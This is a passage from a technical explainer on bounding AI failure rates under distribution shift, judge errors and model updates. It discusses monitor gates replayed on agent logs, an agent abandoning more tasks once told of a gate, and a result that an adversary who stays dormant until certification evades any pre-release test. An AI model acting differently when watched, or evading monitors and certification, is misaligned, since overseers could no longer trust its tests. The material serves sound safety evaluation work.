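| Failure rate before the shift | Smallest shift for a 2.5-fold rise | Largest rise within 0.05 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.092 nats | 2.1-fold |
| 1% | 0.0080 nats | 5.5-fold |
| 0.2% | 0.0016 nats | 14-fold |
| 0.01% | 0.00008 nats | 129-fold |

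A KL budget that suits common failures is therefore much too loose for rare ones. A weight cap avoids this problem, because a cap of 2.5 limits the rise to 2.5-fold at any failure rate. The ratio q/p is also the average weight of the failures. In OpenAI's data, this average was at most about 2.5 in each of the 20 categories, although some kinds of prompt could have become much more than 2.5 times as common.

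With only one such measurement, a developer should leave a margin, for instance by setting the cap at 5, twice the observed factor.

Restricting the direction of the shift also tightens the bound. In the running example, if only the three categories can change, the largest rise within 0.05 nats falls from 14-fold to 3.7-fold.

For rare failures, the easiest shift budget to defend is probably a cap on the weight of each recorded category. The developer can first set the cap at the largest past rise in any category's share, measured over periods as long as the one the bound will cover, and raise it if someone expects a bigger change.

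## Changes and errors that reweighting does not capture

A cap on how common each category can become gives a valid bound only if the model keeps failing at the same rate within each category and the recorded verdicts are correct. If medical prompts in the running example rise to 5% and an update raises the model's failure rate on them to 20%, the overall failure rate is 1.08%, but reweighting the old results gives 0.68%.

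### Splitting a drop in performance into three parts

Once a developer has some judged outputs from the new mix, they can check how much of a change came from the inputs. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, present a method for this called DISDE. Let f_P(x) and f_Q(x) be the conditional failure rates before and after the change. An analyst can compare the two only on inputs that occur in both mixes, so the method defines a shared distribution S, in which the probability of x is proportional to

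P(x)Q(x) / (P(x) + Q(x))

This is large only for inputs that are common in both mixes. The rise in the failure rate, q − p, is then the sum of three parts:

- **harder but familiar inputs:** E_S[f_P] − E_P[f_P]
- **changed outcomes for the same inputs:** E_S[f_Q − f_P]
- **unfamiliar inputs:** E_Q[f_Q] − E_S[f_Q]

The analyst trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the two samples are the same size, each old result gets a weight proportional to the classifier's probability that its input is new, and each new result gets a weight proportional to the probability that its input is old. The weighted averages of the old and new results estimate E_S[f_P] and E_S[f_Q], respectively, and the unweighted averages give p and q.

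The case studies used census data to predict whether someone has a job, and satellite images to classify land use. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each part accounted for.

| Change | Harder but familiar inputs | Changed outcomes | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs: West Virginia to Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Jobs: people aged 25 or under to all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
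| Jobs: too many people aged 25 or under to all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Satellite images, ordinary training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Satellite images, DANN training | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

Reweighting the old results can account for a shift toward harder familiar inputs, or toward unfamiliar inputs if the old data includes at least a few of them. In the third row, reweighting could explain nearly the whole drop because the old data included people of all ages. The old data in the second row had nobody over 25, so reweighting could explain almost none of the drop. In the first row, about three-quarters of the drop came from changed outcomes, which reweighting does not capture.

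The researchers created the Maryland problem by deliberately leaving education out of the data. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment, so people with the same recorded features had different chances of having a job depending on the state. When education was included, a model trained in West Virginia was 70% accurate in Maryland, compared with 61% without it. An apparent change in outcomes can therefore be an input shift in a feature that nobody recorded, like the hard medical questions in the running example. The remedy is then to record the feature and reweight again.

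The satellite rows show how much the split depends on how the inputs are described. Both networks lost about seven points of accuracy on the same later images, and the analysis described each image by the network's own internal features. DANN (domain adversarial neural network) trains these features to look the same for old and new images. It largely succeeded, but most of its drop was then counted as a change in outcomes. When features look the same for old and new inputs, reweighting on them gives weights close to 1 and predicts almost no change, however large the real change is.

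The part of the change that DISDE attributes to changed outcomes can also be smaller than the error in a reweighted estimate, because the part for unfamiliar inputs already uses the new failure rates. In the running example with 5% medical prompts and a medical failure rate of 20%, the shared mix has 1.7% medical prompts. The 0.88-point rise splits into 0.08 points for harder familiar inputs, 0.14 for changed outcomes and 0.66 for unfamiliar inputs, but reweighting misses 0.40 points of the rise.

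An older two-way split gives the 0.40 directly. It divides the change into an input part, E_Q[f_P] − E_P[f_P], and an outcome part, E_Q[f_Q − f_P], which equals the error of reweighting. But it requires the old failure rate for every new input, which old data can't provide for inputs they don't contain. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from this split, then searches for subgroups above a minimum size whose performance fell by more than a minimum amount. A domain expert chooses both thresholds in advance. In the running example, the search should find medical prompts, which account for the whole outcome part.

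It is hard to say how often the outcome for a given input changes in practice. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes input shifts as dominant in vision and language, and changed outcomes as prevalent in tabular data, where important variables are often missing. This is mildly reassuring for prompts, but it concerns fixed tasks with stable correct answers. Developers also update deployed language models, which can change the outcome for the same prompt.

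### After an update to the model, its tools or its instructions

After a developer retrains the model or rewrites its system prompt, it is best to rerun the test, since the prompts can be reused and only the new outputs need verdicts. A small rerun may miss a real change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the medical failure rate from 12% to 20%, the developer needs to test about 330 medical prompts before the update and 330 after it. With the 100 medical prompts in the running example, the test would often miss that rise.

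Reweighting can cover some changes to tools if the log records how each tool behaved. Suppose a search tool timed out on 200 of the 10,000 test prompts, and the model failed on 8 of those and 12 of the rest. If timeouts rise from 2% to 6% of cases, the failure rate rises from 0.2% to 0.36%. Subbaswamy and colleagues provide a worst-case version of this calculation, which holds the mix of prompts fixed and lets the distribution of the tool's behaviour given the prompt vary within a divergence budget. Reweighting works only for behaviour that appears in the log, so a new tool, or a new kind of error from an old one, requires new tests. Differences in the test environment caused most of the largest errors in OpenAI's deployment simulation.

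If new tests are impossible, for instance because the update doesn't exist yet, the developer can use the separate allowance for changed outcomes described earlier. Ai and Ren apply the same allowance to every input, which allows too much change where failures are rare. An allowance of 0.01 nats lets the medical failure rate rise from 12% to about 17%, and the everyday rate from 0.033% to 0.54%, a 16-fold increase. Everyday prompts account for more than half of the resulting rise in the overall rate.

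For rare failures, I would cap the factor by which each conditional failure rate can increase. If no conditional rate more than doubles, the overall rate at most doubles, from 0.68% to 1.4%. The worst-case bound also doubles, so the 0.87% bound for a weight cap of 5 on the three categories becomes 1.7%.

### Agents and the first changed step

Each step in an agent's task depends on the results of earlier steps. If a change to the system alters one action, the agent sees a different result, and every later step can differ from the log. If each step had a 2% chance of changing, about 55% of 40-step episodes would change in at least one step.

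In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) work out what old logs can still contribute. In their main example, a second model, called the monitor, scores how risky each of an agent's commands looks. The log comes from a period when every command ran, and the developer now wants to add a gate that acts on any command scoring above a threshold.

The method replays each logged episode under the new rule until the first deviation, the step where the new rule would act differently. If an episode's commands score 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, a gate with a threshold of 0.94 first acts on the third command. What happens next depends on the episode and the kind of gate:

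- If no score exceeds the threshold, nothing changes and the recorded outcome stands.
- If the gate ends the episode, the developer declares what a stop counts as, such as a failed task with no further harm. Any harm before the stop still counts.
- If the gate refuses the command and lets the agent try again, the log can't show what follows, because no logged agent ever received a refusal.

For retries, the developer can save copies of the agent's working environment during the original runs, restore each one at the refused command, and run only the rest of the episode. Without reruns, the log still gives bounds. Let h be the share of episodes whose harm is already settled, and m the share that remains open. Then

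h ≤ harm rate under the new gate ≤ h + m

depending on whether none or all of the open episodes end in harm.

In the main experiment, the researchers logged 7,200 episodes of an agent working on a computer's command line. They counted an episode as harmful if the agent broke a rule of the test environment. One retry gate would have refused a command in 41% of the episodes. From the log alone, the harm rate under this gate could be anywhere from 10.0% to 45.1%. Rerunning the refused episodes from saved copies gave 15.8%, and a live test gave 16.5%. Treating every refusal as the end of the episode would have given 10.0%, and ignoring the gate would have given 34.5%.

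The reruns were close, but the live harm rate was higher in all four comparisons of this kind, by 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points. Imperfect restoration could explain this gap. If the probabilities in restored runs are off by at most γ (in total variation), the estimated harm rate is off by at most γ times the share of rerun episodes. The tests also covered only one family of models, and the agents weren't trying to evade oversight.

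Replay assumes that nothing except the gate changes and that the agent does not act differently in anticipation of it. When the researchers mentioned the gate in the agent's instructions, the agent abandoned more tasks than expected from the replayed logs.

If the log records only whether harm occurred, and not at which step, nobody can tell whether stopping the episode would have prevented it. In one test of a gate that ends episodes, the upper limit on harm was 6.4% when the log recorded harm step by step and 15.9% when it did not.

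Almost no logged episodes can be replayed after the model is replaced. A new model reproduced none of 99 logged episodes, while the original model, given the same inputs and random seeds, reproduced them all. The old episodes can still supply tasks for a new test, but their outcomes can't be reused.

If the mix of tasks also changes, an analyst can weight whole episodes, which makes h and m weighted shares. A weight cap of Γ can multiply the open share, m, by up to Γ. For the gate above, m is 35%, so a cap of 2 could raise it to 70% and make the bounds nearly useless. Reruns are therefore more valuable when the developer also expects the tasks to change.

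### People who search for failures

A shift budget assumes that the mix of prompts changes independently of the model. But some users try many prompts and share the ones that make the model fail, so the new mix depends on the model's weaknesses.

Suppose one of the 20 failed prompts in the running example fails every time, and people share it until it makes up 1% of all prompts. The overall failure rate rises to about 1.2%. The shift is only 0.036 nats, but the prompt has a weight of 100, far above any cap based on ordinary usage. If it reaches 5% of prompts, the failure rate is 5.2%, the shift is 0.26 nats and the weight is 500. The size of the shift depends on how many people want the output and how quickly they share the prompt, and old usage records contain little evidence about either. People may also share a failing prompt that the evaluation set never included.

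Fixing the prompt doesn't restore the old budget, because users can search the updated model for another prompt that causes failures. For these users, the only safe bound is the highest failure rate on any single input they could find, which may be close to 100%.

A larger or stricter test before release doesn't solve this. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) considers an adversary who can influence a system during and after its assessment. The assessment ends in a certificate that nobody can withdraw, and nobody inspects the system afterwards. The adversary can see when the certificate is issued, and until then does nothing that would make the results differ from an unattacked system's.

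Because the results have exactly the same distribution in both cases, every possible test certifies the attacked system as often as the unattacked one. Let v be the failure rate when the adversary acts and p the rate when they don't. If the test certifies an unattacked system with probability at least 1 − γ, the expected number of extra failures over the next H uses is at least

H(v − p)(1 − γ)

For 1,000 uses, v = 5%, p = 0.2% and γ = 5%, this is about 46 extra failures. The number of test cases doesn't appear in the formula. A stricter test helps only by certifying fewer unattacked systems. The theorem doesn't show that such an adversary exists, and one who can't keep their access or can't hide during the test may do less damage.

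Singh responds by proposing a monitor that runs after release and permanently shuts the system down once there is enough evidence that its failure rate exceeds a reference rate. The monitor uses the same kind of betting argument as the limit on new failure types. With this monitor, the number of failures above the reference rate grows roughly as √H instead of H, even if the adversary can see the monitor's calculations.

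In a simulated environment with 24 tasks per run, this monitor reduced violations from 12.0 to 3.8 per run and raised no false alarms in 48 runs without an adversary. But about half the tasks never ran, because the system had already shut down. Among the tasks that ran, the violation rate fell from 50% to about 31%.

The guarantee is also loose when failures are rare. With a reference failure rate of 0.2%, a million uses and a 5% chance of a false alarm, it allows about 8,400 failures beyond the 2,000 expected. The monitor may do better in practice.

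The developer can also claim only that the bound covers ordinary changes in usage, excluding people who look for failures. Testers who try to make the model fail can then separately measure how hard such failures are to find. Averaging the two results into one failure rate would require knowing what share of users will look for failures.

### Errors by the automated judge

The calculations so far treat every recorded verdict as correct. Suppose an automated judge flags 20 of 10,000 outputs, but ten of those flags are wrong, so the true failure rate is 0.1% rather than the measured 0.2%. The worst mix within 0.05 nats gives every flagged result a weight of about 14, which produces a bound of 2.9%, and half of that comes from acceptable outputs. With correct verdicts, the bound would be 2.3%.

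Missed failures make the bound too low. If all 20 flags are right but the judge missed another 20 failures, the calculation counts the missed ones as successes and slightly reduces their weight. The bound stays at 2.9%, but it should be 3.7%. If the judge can't recognise any errors on some topic, the measured failure rate for that topic is zero, and no reweighting can reveal those failures.

Wrong flags matter less when only the inputs can shift. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable outputs regardless of the prompt, those flags add about 0.1 percentage points to the estimated failure rate under any mix of prompts. They add more when they are concentrated in a kind of prompt that gains weight.

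Judge errors, or at least disagreements, do cluster in this way. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of a judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 applied each version to the same replies by six models to 400 harmful requests. DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful replies ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 percentage points. Versions that differed only in surface wording were up to 20.1 points apart. For GPT-4.1, the range across all 12 versions was only 2.1 points.

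The disagreement varied widely by topic. The harmful rate moved by 39.6 points between versions for copyright requests, by at most 5.4 points for any other category, and not at all for harassment. Copyright made up a quarter of the requests, so it alone could move the overall rate by about 10 points. In a new mix with twice the share of copyright requests, that effect would double. A reweighted failure rate can therefore depend more on the judge's wording than the original rate did.

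Zhang had no human verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show which wording is best. The simplest response is to recalculate the bound with several wordings and report the range. This shows how much the wording affects the bound, but all the versions could share the same mistakes.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Human reviewers can measure those mistakes on a sample. Let t be the hit rate, the share of real failures that the judge flags, and a the false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable outputs that it flags. If the true failure rate is p, then

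share of outputs flagged = tp + a(1 − p)

If 0.2% of outputs are flagged, the hit rate t is 100% and the false-alarm rate a is 0.1%, then the failure rate p is 0.1%. But t and a are estimated from human verdicts, and when there are few of these, a small error in either estimate can distort p.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate p, t and a together from a small set of outputs with verdicts from both humans and the judge, and a much larger set with the judge's verdicts alone. The method uses maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make all the recorded counts most probable, but it restricts t and a to ranges calculated from the small set, by default 75% credible intervals. These limits make the estimate less variable but introduce some bias if the true values lie outside them.

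On a set of toxic comments and a set of language model replies, the mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with the best unstratified alternatives. Estimating the judge's error rates separately for outputs where it was more or less confident reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30%. These reductions make the typical error up to about 5% and 16% smaller, and the largest came when human verdicts were scarce.

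When failures are rare, errors in the false-alarm rate a bias the estimate far more than errors in the hit rate t. Shen and colleagues show that equal small errors in a and t bias it in the ratio (1 − p) to p. At a failure rate of 0.2%, an error in a therefore causes 499 times as much bias as an equal error in t. Measuring the false-alarm rate precisely enough is difficult. If humans review 1,000 acceptable outputs and the judge flagged none of them, the 75% interval for a still runs from about 0.01% to 0.21%, so every flag in the running example could be a false alarm.

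With only 20 flags, it is easier to have people check them all, which removes the false alarms. To bound the rate of missed failures, they also need to check a random sample of the outputs that the judge passed. Suppose they confirm ten of the 20 flags and find no failures among 3,000 passed outputs. With 95% confidence that both limits hold, at most 0.18% of outputs are failures that the judge flags and at most 0.12% are failures that it misses. The true failure rate is then at most 0.31%, and the worst-case rate under a shift of up to 0.05 nats is at most 3.3%.

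These limits apply to the old mix, and the worst-case step then covers any shift within the budget. A correction based on t and a is less reliable under a shift because it assumes the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on the new mix as on the old one. Measuring t and a separately for each category weakens that assumption, but each category then needs its own human verdicts.
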